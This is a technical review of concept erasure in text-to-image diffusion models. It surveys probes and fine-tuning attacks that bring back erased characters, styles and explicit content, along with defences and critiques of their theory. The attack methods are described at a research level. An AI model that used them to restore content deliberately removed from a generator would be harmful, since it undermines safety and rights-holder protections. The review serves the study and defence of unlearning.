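The original model's cat features can't be used to compare an erased model with a retrained one. Training from scratch generally gives a network different internal patterns, so those features wouldn't work in the retrained model. Textual inversion avoids this problem because each model can learn its own new word from the same pictures.

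Low scores are no more conclusive. Pikachu scored only 0.21 after SPEED, but 0.64 with another probe that had the same access and chose its features differently. For Spider-Man after MACE, the same change raised the score from 0.03 to 0.48. Monet's style scored zero after all six methods, but a signal that did not use the dictionary scored 0.88 after ESD-u, though the pictures had his brushwork without his compositions. Shi and colleagues therefore limit each negative result to the features, places and strengths they tried, so a studio could not treat Pikachu's low scores as proof of removal.

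### What each probe needs and supplies

All these probes require access to the inside of the erased model, so an outsider can normally use them only on open weights. They differ in what else they need and how much they reveal to the model:

| Probe | Needed besides the erased model | Supplied to the model | What a failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned word (Pham and colleagues) | Pictures of the concept | One embedding fitted to those pictures | The search found no working word |
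| Starting noise (Rusanovsky and colleagues) | A picture and its caption | Possibly the whole picture | The model cannot reproduce that picture from plausible noise |
| Half-finished picture (Lu and colleagues) | The original model | A rough composition | The model does not complete the concept from that start |
| Added noise (Lu and colleagues) | A detector to choose the best picture | Nothing about the concept beyond its name | Wandering from the usual path did not reach the concept |
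| Least effort (Zhu) | Two image-recognition models | Nudges towards the concept, counted as cost | The search found no cheap path |
| Internal features (Shi and colleagues) | The original model and paired prompts | Thirty values from the original model | That signal did not work at those places and strengths |

Recovering an erased concept is stronger evidence that the model retained it when the probe supplies little of the concept itself, so a success in the added-noise test is the most informative. If the probe supplies much of the concept and the model still fails, that is stronger evidence of erasure. For example, a model that cannot complete a parachute that the original model has half drawn has lost more than one that merely fails to respond to the word "parachute", but auditors still need to check that it can complete other objects. A different probe might also recover the concept,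 as researchers have repeatedly found one that worked where another had not.

### Identifying what someone erased

These audits assume that the auditor knows which concept to look for. *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents TRACER, a method that doesn't require that knowledge. TRACER needs the model's weights from before and after the erasure, and a list of candidate words. It generates no pictures, and the auditor doesn't need to know which erasure method the company used.

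UCE shows why this can work. When it erases a single name $c$, the change to a matrix is one column multiplied by the row $c^TM^{-1}$, where $M$ is the matrix that UCE's formula inverts. Writing $\Delta W$ for the change,

$$\Delta W^{T}\Delta W=\|W^{\text{old}}(c_*-c)\|^2\;M^{-1}c\,c^{T}M^{-1}.$$

The only direction left in this product is $M^{-1}c$, a distorted copy of the erased name's embedding. Anyone can apply a similar distortion to the embeddings of a list of words and look for the one that matches this direction.

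TRACER does this for edits in general. It combines the products from all the changed matrices that receive the same kind of input into a "footprint" $G$, and measures how much of it a set of words $S$ explains:

$$\phi(S)=\frac{\operatorname{tr}(P_S\,G\,P_S)}{\operatorname{tr}(G)},$$

where $P_S$ keeps only the directions that those words span. The program adds the word that explains most of what remains, and repeats this a fixed number of times. After each addition it records how clearly the best remaining word stands out from the rest. A sharp drop in this record suggests that the erased concepts have run out, and the number of words added by then is the estimate of how many concepts the company erased.

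Deng and colleagues tested TRACER mainly on everyday objects and counted a result as correct only if it named every erased object and no others. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, TRACER was right every time when up to 20 objects had been erased with UCE or up to 10 with MACE. With ESD, it was right every time for one or three objects and 94 per cent of the time for five, although it scored 100 per cent for five in another experiment in the same paper. It also identified every set of up to ten objects that the researchers erased from FLUX.1 with the ScaPre method.

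TRACER found all of the erased objects in seconds. Comparing pictures from before and after erasure worked far less well. Given the correct number of erased objects and a list of 1,000 names, this method found 92 per cent of the erased objects when UCE had removed one, but only 37 per cent when UCE had removed five. Erasing one object also changes how the model draws others, so the pictures do not clearly show which objects the company chose to erase.

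Identifying an erased concept does not restore it or show that the model still contains it, because the method compares the weights before and after erasure, and even a perfect erasure would change them. But a company that erases someone's likeness from a public model without naming them may reveal the name by releasing the new weights. The method fails if the erased concept is not on the list of candidates or if the original model is unavailable. Retraining would probably defeat it too, because every weight would change and the difference would no longer point to a few words.

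## Theories of why erased concepts return

Any theory must explain why erased concepts return more often in some cases than in others. Fine-tuning on other celebrities restored nearly all the faces that ESD had erased and almost none that UCE had erased, although both methods changed only the cross-attention layers. Training aimed at an erased object, however, often restored it even after UCE.

Researchers have proposed three explanations. Erasure may break only the link between words and pictures, it may change the weights so little that ordinary training reverses the change, or it may rely on directions in the weights that are shared with other concepts. More than one explanation can be true of the same model.

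### A broken link between words and pictures

The simplest explanation is that erasure changes how a model responds to a concept's name but not the model's stored information about what the concept looks like. UCE does this by design, since it edits only the matrices that process the prompt. In *On the Vulnerability of Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Beerens, Richardson and colleagues (2025) draw the same conclusion about erasure in general from activations inside the network. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (not the similarly titled work by George and colleagues) describes a similar effect in networks that end in a classifier, where much of the apparent forgetting comes from a mismatch between the network's internal features and the last layer, which turns those features into labels.

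If erasure breaks only the link between a concept and its name, the concept should reappear whenever something bypasses the name. Learned words and added noise both brought erased concepts back. Lu and colleagues, who ran the added-noise test, also tried an ordinary sampler (the routine that removes noise step by step) that puts back a little random noise after each step. With this sampler, the classifier found the erased concept in 20.4 per cent of images after ESD-x and 16.9 per cent after UCE. With the usual sampler, which adds no noise, the figures were close to zero. If the researchers kept the best of several pictures, as in their main test, a typical user would see the concept less often.

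They also sketch a proof that added noise gives an erased concept some chance of returning. The proof assumes that the erased model's predictions still contain weak signals of the concept, which is the point in dispute. Its conclusion is also very weak. Random noise can push a half-finished picture anywhere, so even a retrained model has some tiny chance of producing the concept.

The explanation fails for ESD-u, which changes the layers that shape an object's appearance but not the cross-attention layers. If the explanation held, golf balls would have been harder to restore after ESD-u than after ESD-x. In tests by Aladawi and colleagues, however, they returned after the first fine-tuning set with ESD-u and only after the fourth with ESD-x. The researchers suggest that ordinary fine-tuning changes the same layers as ESD-u and so can undo it directly.

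A broken link explains why there is something left to restore, but not what restores it. It also can't explain why ESD-x and UCE differ so much, since both break the link in the same layers.

### Weights that stay close to the original

A network normally trains until its error stops falling, when its weights have settled in a minimum. Yuan and colleagues argue that erasure training never reaches this point.

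Some erasure methods increase the model's error on pictures of the concept, and that error can grow without limit. Others train the model to treat a picture of a car as if its caption said "bird". When the picture contains little noise, the car is clearly visible, so there is no sensible prediction for the model to make for a bird. The model being trained also produces the target prediction, so the target shifts as the weights change.

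Erasure training also includes a term that preserves the model's other abilities, which keeps the weights near their original values. The erased model therefore ends up on a slope close to the old minimum, and further training on ordinary pictures lets it slide back. DiMUM, a defence against this, uses a loss that does converge.

This account fits SalUn and Scissorhands, which became much harder to reverse after longer erasure training, but it fits ESD poorly. ESD trains the model towards the predictions of a frozen copy of the original. Because this target is fixed, the squared distance from it has a minimum. Yet Van Gogh's style came back almost completely even after 5,000 steps of erasure with ESD.

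Very small networks allow a more direct test. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, trained two-layer networks to recognise whether a list of true-or-false variables satisfies any of several clauses, such as "variables 6, 10, 11 and 15 are all true". Each clause plays the part of a concept, and the researchers can read it directly from the weights. They erased one clause, fine-tuned the network for up to 60 passes through the data, and counted the passes until it again recognised 80 per cent of the cases that satisfied the clause:

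| Erasure method | Distance from the original clause weights | Fine-tuned on the erased clause | Fine-tuned only on other clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000–0.002 | 7 passes, every run | 37 passes, 46% of runs |
| Task Vector | 0.004–0.017 | 10 passes, every run | 14 passes, 83% of runs |
| Distillation | 0.989–1.013 | 17 passes, every run | no run |

Unrelated training could reverse the two methods that left the weights nearly unchanged, but not distillation. In distillation, a new network learns to imitate the old one using only data without the erased concept, so it never receives the old weights. A distance of 0 means the weights for the concept point in the same direction as before, and 1 means they are at right angles. The numbers of passes are medians.

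Closeness seems to matter more than convergence. Task Vector's erasures were the easiest to reverse with unrelated data, even though its final step only subtracts a fixed change from the weights and so has no loss that could fail to converge.

But closeness alone does not explain why the weights go back. Many settings of the weights draw nine classes well, but only some of them also draw aeroplanes, and there is no obvious reason why training on the nine classes should lead to those. UCE changes only weights in the cross-attention layers, so the model stays close to the original, yet unrelated training restored almost nothing.

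Kodama and colleagues looked for what moves the weights back after erasure. For each clause, they compared the weight changes from erasure and from later fine-tuning, and calculated how much of the second change lay along the same line as the first. After erasure with Task Vector and training on unrelated clauses, the average share was between 0.96 and 1.00, whereas a random direction would give about 0.42 for a clause of four variables. The share would be the same whether the weights moved back or further away, but the erased clause became recognisable again, so they presumably moved back. This rules out random drift as the main cause, at least in networks this small.

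### Directions that concepts share

New training can undo an erasure if both change the same weights. Let $g_{\text{new}}$ be the gradient of the error on the new pictures and $g_{\text{erase}}$ the gradient of the loss that the erasure method minimised. A small training step of size $\lambda$ on the new pictures changes the erasure loss by about

$$-\lambda\,\langle g_{\text{new}},g_{\text{erase}}\rangle ,$$

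so it weakens the erasure when the product is negative. Aladawi and colleagues state this condition with the opposite sign, although their description of its effect is correct.

They also provide some evidence for this. They took a model from which ESD-u had erased golf balls and gave it extra erasure training, restricted so that it would not disturb a chosen group of other concepts. When the group consisted of things that look like golf balls, such as ping-pong balls, pearls, marbles and eggs, golf balls returned after the fourth fine-tuning set instead of the first. When it consisted of tennis balls, footballs and basketballs, golf balls returned after the second.

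This suggests that concepts share weights because they look alike, not because they belong to the same category. The evidence is indirect because the comparison shows when golf balls came back but not which way the gradients pointed. The treatment made no difference after erasure with ESD-x. The researchers think fine-tuning only has to reconnect the word to the picture in that case.

Shared directions could also explain why UCE is stable. Erasing one name affects another only as far as the two overlap, and UCE's list of protected concepts keeps that overlap small for the names on it, so fine-tuning on those names has almost no damage to repair. The ten celebrities Suriyakumar and colleagues used for fine-tuning came from the tests of MACE and were probably on UCE's list. ESD has no such list and damaged other people's faces as well. Fine-tuning on other faces could therefore repair that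 damage and undo the erasure in the process.

This is an inference from UCE's formula, and it cannot be the whole explanation, because EraseDiff also trains to preserve other images and most of its erased celebrities still returned. A simple test would be to fine-tune a UCE model on celebrities outside the protected list. If the erased faces came back, UCE's stability would depend on what the customer trains on.

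### The linear model and its two bounds

Suriyakumar and colleagues try to prove that overlap causes resurgence. They replace the network with a single matrix $W$, which predicts the noise in a noisy picture $x_t$ as $Wx_t$. Picture and noise mix as in a full diffusion model, with $\alpha$ short for $\bar\alpha_t$, and training minimises the average of $\|Wx_t-\epsilon\|^2$. The erased concept occupies a set of directions $\mathcal C$, and $P_{\mathcal C}$ keeps only the part of a vector that lies in them. The concept counts as erased when $P_{\mathcal C}W=0$. The gradients from the fine-tuning data span another set of directions, $\mathcal S$, and the overlap between the two is

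$$\gamma=\lambda_{\min}(P_{\mathcal S}P_{\mathcal C}P_{\mathcal S}),$$

where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue.

The first bound concerns the pressure that fine-tuning puts on the erased directions:

$$\|P_{\mathcal C}\nabla\mathcal L\|\;\ge\;2\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\sqrt{\gamma}.$$

The second concerns how far the weights move in response, where $\lambda^{\mathcal C}_{\max}$ is the largest variance of the fine-tuning pictures within the erased directions:

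$$\|P_{\mathcal C}\Delta W\|\;\ge\;\frac{2\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\sqrt{\gamma}}{\alpha\lambda^{\mathcal C}_{\max}+(1-\alpha)}.$$

The researchers conclude that any overlap, however small, makes some resurgence inevitable. But their bounds depend on $\gamma$, the smallest eigenvalue, which can be zero even when there is overlap. Within the fine-tuning directions, this eigenvalue belongs to the direction that overlaps least with the concept, so it is zero unless every direction overlaps. For example, if the concept occupies one direction and fine-tuning uses two, some combination of the two is at right angles to the concept, and $\gamma=0$. Taken over the whole space, as the formula is written, $\gamma$ is zero unless the erased concept fills the entire space. When $\gamma=0$, the bounds show only that a length is at least zero.

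The first bound is true, but not because of overlap. Working out the gradient exactly at the erased weights gives

$$P_{\mathcal C}\nabla\mathcal L=-2\sqrt{1-\alpha}\;P_{\mathcal C},$$

which contains nothing about the fine-tuning pictures. The pressure is the same whether they show superheroes or shoes. The published proof arrives at the bound by a different route, which includes a faulty step: it adds the lengths of two components as if they could never cancel each other.

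The second bound does not follow from its proof. The supporting lemma divides the gradient by twice the denominator, so combining it with the first bound cancels the 2 in the numerator and leaves half the printed value. The researchers also state the bound for any update within the erased directions, but a tiny update would violate it. The proof covers only one step of the best possible length along the gradient.

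### A worked example with one direction

With a single direction, the matrix becomes one number $w$, and the overlap is complete, $\gamma=1$. Let $s^2$ be the variance of the fine-tuning pictures along that direction. Setting the derivative of the average error to zero gives the best weight,

$$w^*=\frac{\sqrt{1-\alpha}}{\alpha s^2+1-\alpha}.$$

At the noise level $\alpha=0.5$, the results are:

| | Pictures vary along the direction ($s^2=1$) | Pictures do not vary along it ($s^2=0$) |
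|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the "erased" weight $w=0$ | −1.41 | −1.41 |
| Best weight, and so the distance from zero | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| Least distance according to the printed bound | 1.41 | 2.83 |

The printed bound is twice the true distance in both columns. The more serious problem is what a weight of zero means.

Suppose that variation along this direction makes a picture show a cartoon fox. If no training picture varied along it, everything there must be noise, and the correct noise prediction is $x_t/\sqrt{0.5}$, or 1.41 times the input. A retrained model therefore has a weight of 1.41, which removes everything along the direction, so the model never draws the fox. A model with weight zero predicts no noise there and leaves all of it in the picture, so it has lost the ability to remove noise along that direction.

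The theorem therefore measures how strongly training repairs a damaged direction, not whether the fox returns. In the right-hand column, the weight moves furthest when the fine-tuning pictures contain no fox, and it moves to the value at which the model never draws one. The researchers interpret such large movements as a sign that the model is especially sensitive to reactivation.

If erasure had instead left the weight at 1.41, fine-tuning on pictures without the fox would produce no gradient. If the new pictures varied slightly along the direction, say with $s^2=0.1$, the weight would move to 1.29, but so would a retrained model's weight. The error in this linear model has only one minimum, and its location depends only on the new pictures, so with enough training the original, erased and retrained models all end up with the same weights.

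Such a model cannot retain hidden knowledge of an eleventh actor's face while it trains on ten others, whereas a large network can, because many different settings of the network fit the same data. Suriyakumar and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis may not extend to nonlinear models. Their experiments are good evidence that erased concepts return. Shared directions remain a plausible reason, but the theorem adds no support for that explanation.

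### The recoverability theorem in LURE

The theorem in *LURE* helps only someone who already has the original weights, and its formula shows why. Sun and colleagues define a score $\mathcal F$ that is near zero when the model's output fits the prompt and higher when it does not. Erasure raises the score for the concept's name. Write $\theta_0$ and $\theta_e$ for the original and erased weights, and $z_0$ and $z_e$ for the best-fitting compressed pictures under each. The change that brings the concept back is then

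$$\delta_\theta=\mathcal H_\theta^{-1}\big[\nabla_\theta\mathcal F(\theta_0,z_0)-\nabla_\theta\mathcal F(\theta_e,z_e)\big],$$

where $\mathcal H_\theta$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the score. In the simplest case, where the score is quadratic in the weights and the picture stays the same, the bracket equals $\mathcal H_\theta(\theta_0-\theta_e)$. The formula then reduces to $\delta_\theta=\theta_0-\theta_e$, an instruction to put the original weights back.

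The formula also requires $\mathcal H_\theta$ to have an inverse, and in a generator with cross-attention it generally has none at a minimum. The weight that a word gets depends on the product of a query and a key, so doubling the matrix behind the keys and halving the one behind the queries leaves every picture unchanged. The score does not change along such a rescaling, so $\mathcal H_\theta$, its matrix of second derivatives, has no inverse at a minimum. The argument also relies on the implicit function theorem, which applies only near a given point, and the assumptions don't ensure that the erased weights are near enough.

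Even where a suitable change exists, training may not find it. When Sun and colleagues simply fine-tuned a model on three erased objects together, with three pictures of each, it drew a recognisable English springer in 9.6 per cent of images. Their full method reached 92.0 per cent, but the theorem doesn't explain why it works.

### What certified removal would guarantee

All of this theory concerns how erasure fails. Certified removal approaches the problem from the other side, by proving that the result is nearly indistinguishable from a retrained model. *A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data* (2025) gives the standard definition, which allows for the randomness in training. Let $M_u$ be the model after removal and $M_r$ the retrained model. For every set $T$ of possible models, the guarantee requires

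$$P(M_u\in T)\le e^{\kappa}P(M_r\in T)+\delta$$

and the same with the two models exchanged. The numbers $\kappa$ and $\delta$ are small, and both are zero for a perfect match. With $\kappa=0.1$, for example, an outcome that has a 1 per cent chance under retraining has at most about a 1.1 per cent chance after removal, plus $\delta$.

A guarantee about the weights would be very valuable to a rights holder because it covers whatever anyone does with them later. Fine-tuning starts from the weights, so if they are nearly indistinguishable from those of a retrained model, fine-tuning either model gives nearly indistinguishable results. The erased concept would then be hardly more likely to return than in a retrained model. A guarantee about outputs alone would not ensure this, since two models can produce the same pictures today and respond differently to further training.

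Large image generators are a poor fit for such proofs. The definition requires a list of examples to remove, and nobody has a complete list for a style or a character. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) points out that certified methods usually need more than the material to be forgotten. Some need the remaining data, and others rely on assumptions about how the model was originally trained. A company that erases a concept from a model it downloaded may not have that data or be able to check those assumptions. The paper also attributes part of the inconsistent behaviour of unlearned models to path dependence, meaning that the result of unlearning depends on how earlier training arrived at the current weights.

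Some unlearning guarantees also imply that unlearning is no faster than retraining. *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (2026) examines proofs that hold for any starting model. If such a proof guarantees a good, certified model after a certain number of steps, the guarantee also covers a start from random weights. Training from random weights on the remaining data is retraining, so retraining would need no more steps than the certified method. The argument assumes that a slightly weaker guarantee takes about as long to reach by retraining. It also applies only to these worst-case proofs, which are stricter than the definition of certified removal requires.

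*Certifying Concept Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) proposes a narrower certificate, which applies to one erased model. It estimates an upper limit on how often the model still produces the concept when the embedding of the concept's name shifts by up to a set distance. The estimate comes from samples because an exact answer would require checking infinitely many embeddings with a perfect detector. By a standard statistical rule, if none of 3,000 independent samples shows the concept, the true rate under the same conditions is below 0.1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence.

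Such a certificate would be stronger evidence than a score from a few prompts, but it depends on the detector and covers only embeddings near the concept's name. A learned word may lie well outside that region. The certificate also applies only to the current model, so a single round of fine-tuning would void it.

### Why open weights can always learn a concept again

Even if a company went further than any certificate and retrained its generator without any pictures of the fox, someone who downloaded the weights could still fine-tune the model on a few. Fine-tuning needs only pictures and captions, and the person running it controls the software and every weight.

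The distilled networks of Kodama and colleagues show the same thing on a small scale. Training on other clauses never restored the missing clause, because the networks retained nothing of it, but training on the clause itself taught it in 17 passes. How the pictures are presented can matter, since the networks did not learn the clause within 60 passes when it was mixed with all the others.

A model that contains no information about the fox will learn it as easily as any other new character. To resist learning the fox while still learning other new characters, the model would have to respond differently to pictures of the fox than to pictures of other unfamiliar characters, so it would still have to contain information about the fox.

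Resistance can still make relearning slower and more expensive, but only up to the point where it is easier to teach the concept to another open model. For models with open weights, removal can guarantee at most that the concept is no easier to teach to the erased model than to one retrained without it.

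## Erasure methods designed to last

Anyone with an open model can teach it an erased character again, but how easily the character returns still matters. Most people who fine-tune a generator have no interest in the character, so a defence that survives their training would prevent most accidental returns. Making deliberate relearning take a hobbyist days instead of minutes would also help. Several methods published since 2024 are designed to do one or both.

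### Simulating the fine-tuning during erasure

Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models*, add an extra objective to an existing erasure method such as ESD or UCE. Each training step simulates an attempt to relearn the concept:

1. The program copies the current model and briefly fine-tunes the copy on pictures of the erased concept.
2. It measures the copy's error on the concept and on harmless material that the model is meant to keep.
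3. It adjusts the erased model so that the same fine-tuning would restore less of the concept and do more damage to the harmless material.

Write $\theta$ for the erased model's parameters, $\theta'$ for those of the fine-tuned copy, $F$ for the pictures of the concept and $R$ for the harmless material. With $\mathcal L$ as the ordinary error in predicting noise, the extra quantity to minimise is

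$$\mathcal L_{\text{meta}}=-\mathcal L(\theta';F)-\zeta\,\big[\mathcal L(\theta';R)-\mathcal L(\theta;R)\big],$$

where $\zeta$ sets how strongly relearning should harm the rest. If the copy takes a single small step of size $\tau$, this is approximately

$$\mathcal L_{\text{meta}}\approx-\mathcal L(\theta;F)+\tau\,\|g_F\|^2+\tau\zeta\,\langle g_F,g_R\rangle ,$$

where $g_F$ and $g_R$ are the gradients of the error on the two sets of pictures. Minimising it makes $g_F$ small, so each step of relearning changes the weights less. It also makes the product $\langle g_F,g_R\rangle$ negative, so a step towards the concept increases the error on the harmless material.

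The only scores that Gao and colleagues report are for explicit images. They applied the defence to six erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, then fine-tuned the models on pictures from another generator, FLUX.1. These are the average shares of test images, in per cent, in which a detector found explicit content:

| Fine-tuning after erasure | Ordinary erasure | With meta-unlearning |
|---|---|---|
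| None | 6.6 | 0.9 |
| 50 steps on explicit pictures | 27.3 | 11.0 |
| 100 steps on explicit pictures | 39.7 | 23.7 |
| 300 steps on explicit pictures | 39.6 | 28.9 |
| 300 steps on harmless pictures | 14.8 | 5.0 |

The defence slows relearning but does not stop it. After 50 steps of fine-tuning, the defended models' average was 60 per cent lower than the undefended models', but after 300 steps it was only 27 per cent lower. Before fine-tuning, the defence did little harm to image quality. FID rose from 17.6 to 19.2 for UCE and fell from 21.4 to 18.5 for one form of ESD.

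A longer simulation unexpectedly weakened the protection. When the simulated fine-tuning was increased from one step to five, the score after real fine-tuning rose from 26.8 to 32.4 per cent.

The evidence for characters and styles consists of sample pictures. Gao and colleagues erased SpongeBob, Snoopy and the styles of Thomas Kinkade and Kelly McKernan from Stable Diffusion XL, then fine-tuned for 100 steps on pictures of the erased concept. In the samples, the concepts returned in models erased with ordinary ESD but not in those erased with meta-unlearning. The defended models' average score for explicit images was higher after 300 steps than after 100, so the samples are little evidence of whether the characters and styles would stay erased under longer training.

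ResAlign, by Li and colleagues, simulates a customer's ordinary fine-tuning as well as deliberate relearning. Let $\mathcal L_h$ be low when the model is bad at drawing unsafe content, and let $\mathcal R$ measure damage to its other abilities. ResAlign minimises

$$\mathcal L_h(\theta)+\alpha\,\mathcal R(\theta)+\beta\,\big[\mathcal L_h(\theta')-\mathcal L_h(\theta)\big].$$

The bracket measures how much of the unwanted ability fine-tuning restores. Calculating its gradient exactly would mean storing every simulated training step, so Li and colleagues approximate the fine-tuned model as

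$$\theta'=\arg\min_{\varphi}\;\mathcal L_{\text{new}}(\varphi)+\frac{1}{2\gamma}\|\varphi-\theta\|^2 ,$$

where $\mathcal L_{\text{new}}$ is the error on the customer's pictures. The customer's training, in other words, lowers that error without moving the weights far. This reduces the problem to a system of linear equations, which a short iteration can solve approximately. The simulations also vary the data, the fine-tuning method and its settings, so that the defence doesn't depend on one kind of customer.

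Li and colleagues report that ResAlign limited unsafe content better than earlier methods, even when the fine-tuning data contained some unsafe images. They did not test it on characters. ResAlign's approximation also suits short fine-tuning better than long training, which can change the model's weights substantially.

The two defences are related, although their formulas look different. For one small step of ordinary fine-tuning, with gradient $g_{\text{new}}$, the bracket in ResAlign is about $\tau\langle g_{\text{new}},g_F\rangle$, the same kind of product as in meta-unlearning. If relearning the concept makes the model worse on some other material, a small step of training on that material also makes it worse at producing the concept. This may be why meta-unlearning helped against harmless fine-tuning too.

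### Damage as a deterrent

Meta-unlearning relies on damage that customers may not accept. Gao and colleagues illustrated this damage with a model from which they had erased explicit content. They fine-tuned it on such content for up to 12 steps and prompted it with "woman". After one step, the picture had no human features. After more steps, the model produced pictures of women again, but at low quality.

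In their samples, 100 steps of fine-tuning on dogs, cats, desks, houses and trees caused no such damage, but none of these resembles the erased content. Fine-tuning on images that do resemble it is a harder case. If a company has erased SpongeBob from a model, a children's illustrator might fine-tune it on drawings of sea creatures with faces, a family might use birthday photographs that include a SpongeBob balloon, and the studio that owns the character might use its own drawings. Aladawi and colleagues object that the induced damage cannot distinguish malicious from legitimate adaptation, and the published tests do not resolve this objection.

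The deterrent is also weak against the people it targets, who lose only a few minutes when the model breaks and can start again from a different open model. A paying customer, however, may have built a product on the model. A company could reasonably release such a model for a narrow purpose if it warned customers, but the defence is hard to justify in a general-purpose generator.

Rights holders have another reason for caution, because if a model deteriorates when it is trained on SpongeBob but not when it is trained on an unfamiliar cartoon, it must still contain some trace of him.

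### Substitute images

Yuan and colleagues take a different approach with DiMUM. They pair each prompt for the erased concept with pictures of something else and train the model on these pairs as if they were ordinary data. If $D_r$ is the material to keep and $D'_u$ the set of mismatched pairs, the loss is

$$\mathbb E_{D_r}\big[\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)\|^2\big]+\beta\,\mathbb E_{D'_u}\big[\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)\|^2\big].$$

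Both loss terms are the usual noise-prediction error, so training can settle at a new minimum, where the prompt for an automobile produces a bird. SalUn also substitutes another class, but it trains the model to match its own predictions for that class instead of training on real pictures of it.

Yuan and colleagues tested DiMUM with DiMRA, their attack by further training on everything except the erased concept. The table shows the peak detector scores on the small CIFAR-10 generator after 20,000 steps of erasure and up to 60,000 steps of further training:

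| Erased class | SalUn, familiar photographs | DiMUM, familiar photographs | SalUn, unseen photographs | DiMUM, unseen photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | 0.187 | 0.028 | 0.042 | 0.010 |
| Automobile | 0.373 | 0.032 | 0.135 | 0.007 |
| Bird | 0.537 | 0.166 | 0.313 | 0.055 |
| Cat | 0.813 | 0.252 | 0.691 | 0.204 |
| Deer | 0.657 | 0.217 | 0.456 | 0.117 |

DiMUM was better in every row and preserved image quality better, with FIDs of 14.7 to 17.5 compared with SalUn's 16.0 to 21.5. Cats still returned in a fifth to a quarter of the images. Doubling the erasure to 40,000 steps, compared with a million steps for the original training, brought the peaks for birds, cats and deer below 0.06.

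Running DiMUM for longer made the erasure of Van Gogh's style from the larger generator more durable. During 10,000 steps of further training, the score for the style peaked at 0.17 after 1,000 steps of DiMUM, 0.02 after 2,000 and 0.01 after 5,000. With 5,000 steps of DiMUM, at least 91 per cent of the images prompted with Van Gogh's name showed the substitute style, Abstractionism, throughout the further training. However, the longest erasure also reduced image quality. FID, for which lower is better, was 40.9 after 2,000 steps but 48.1 after 5,000, whereas SalUn's stayed at about 41. Yuan and colleagues think that the model had not yet settled at its new minimum.

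The test favours DiMUM in one important way: the attack, DiMRA, trains the model on the same material that DiMUM trained it to keep, or something very similar. DiMUM trains on that material until the error stops falling, so the model is already close to a minimum and the attack should change the weights little. Yuan and colleagues did not test fine-tuning on new pictures, such as a customer's photos of their own dog, which would create a different error with a different minimum. They also did not test training on Van Gogh's paintings, which would directly contradict the substitute pairs.

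The choice of substitute also matters. Nobody owns abstractionism, but if a company replaced one illustrator's style with another's, prompts naming the first illustrator would produce images in the second's style.

### Extra erasure training with some directions blocked

Aladawi and colleagues strengthen a model after another method has erased the concept. Their program records the inputs to each layer while the model draws a chosen group of other concepts and finds the main directions of those inputs. It then trains for 100 more steps, on the ESD target if ESD did the erasing, and removes those directions from every update:

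$$g\;\leftarrow\;g-gP ,$$

where $P$ keeps only the blocked directions. The paper claims that this guarantees that later fine-tuning cannot undo the erasure, but the algebra does not support the claim. It ensures that the extra 100 steps leave the layers' responses to the chosen group unchanged. A customer's training software contains no such restriction and can change the weights in any direction.

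The case for the defence therefore rests on experiments. Aladawi and colleagues also ran meta-unlearning for comparison, which makes their paper a test of it by people other than its inventors. After erasing Van Gogh's style and golf balls with ESD-u, they fine-tuned the models on up to 500 pictures of other things, in ten sets:

| | ESD-u alone | With blocked directions | With meta-unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
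| Van Gogh's style returned after | sixth set | did not return | seventh set |
| Highest score for the style | 71.4% | 28.6% | 35.2% |
| Golf balls returned after | first set | fourth set | did not return |
| Highest score for golf balls | 75.0% | 40.0% | 22.5% |
| Extra training time | none | about 6 minutes | about 2 hours |

Each defence did better on a different concept. Aladawi and colleagues suggest that styles are spread across many layers while objects are more concentrated, and that each defence suits one arrangement. One style and one object are too few to establish this. For Van Gogh, the results classed as "did not return" and "returned" differ by less than seven points and fall on either side of a 30 per cent threshold.

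The table also shows the best setting for the number of blocked directions. When the program blocked fewer or more, Van Gogh's style returned after the eighth set. The main results don't include a model that received the same 100 steps without the restriction, so some of the benefit may come from longer erasure alone. They also don't include a measure of general image quality.

The repeat experiment is encouraging for meta-unlearning, which considerably reduced both peaks on concepts for which its inventors had given no scores. But the fine-tuning used no pictures of the erased concept, so the experiment tests resurgence, not the deliberate relearning that meta-unlearning was mainly designed to resist.

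### Robust to prompts, not to training

In much of the work published in 2026, "robust" has a narrower meaning. In *AEGIS* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), it means that the erased concept does not return under altered or related prompts. *Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues, 2026) covers the erasure of characters such as Mickey Mouse and R2D2, but its robustness tests use only a model with explicit content erased and two attacks that search for prompts to bring that content back.

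VisualErase goes further because it also changes what the model draws without a prompt. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VisualErase*, edit each picture of the concept into a version without it, for instance by turning a Van Gogh into a realistic scene with the same layout. If $x_t$ is the noisy original picture and $x_{\text{ref}}$ the edited one, both in compressed form, the model learns to predict

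$$\epsilon_{\text{target}}=\frac{x_t-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\;x_{\text{ref}}}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}} ,$$

which is the noise prediction that would turn the noisy picture into the edited version. It learns this both with the original caption and with an empty one.

None of seven attacks recovered Van Gogh's style in tests, and FID, a measure of image quality where lower is better, rose only from 14.0 to 14.7. One attack ignores the prompt and searches for starting noise that reproduces the style. It succeeded in 66 per cent of cases when Xiang and colleagues trained only with captions, but in none with the full method. This is good evidence that the full method changes more than the link between name and picture. However, all seven attacks leave the model's weights fixed, so they don't test whether fine-tuning could restore the style. ESD-u also changes how the model draws things, yet fine-tuning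 undid it more easily than any other erasure Aladawi and colleagues tested.

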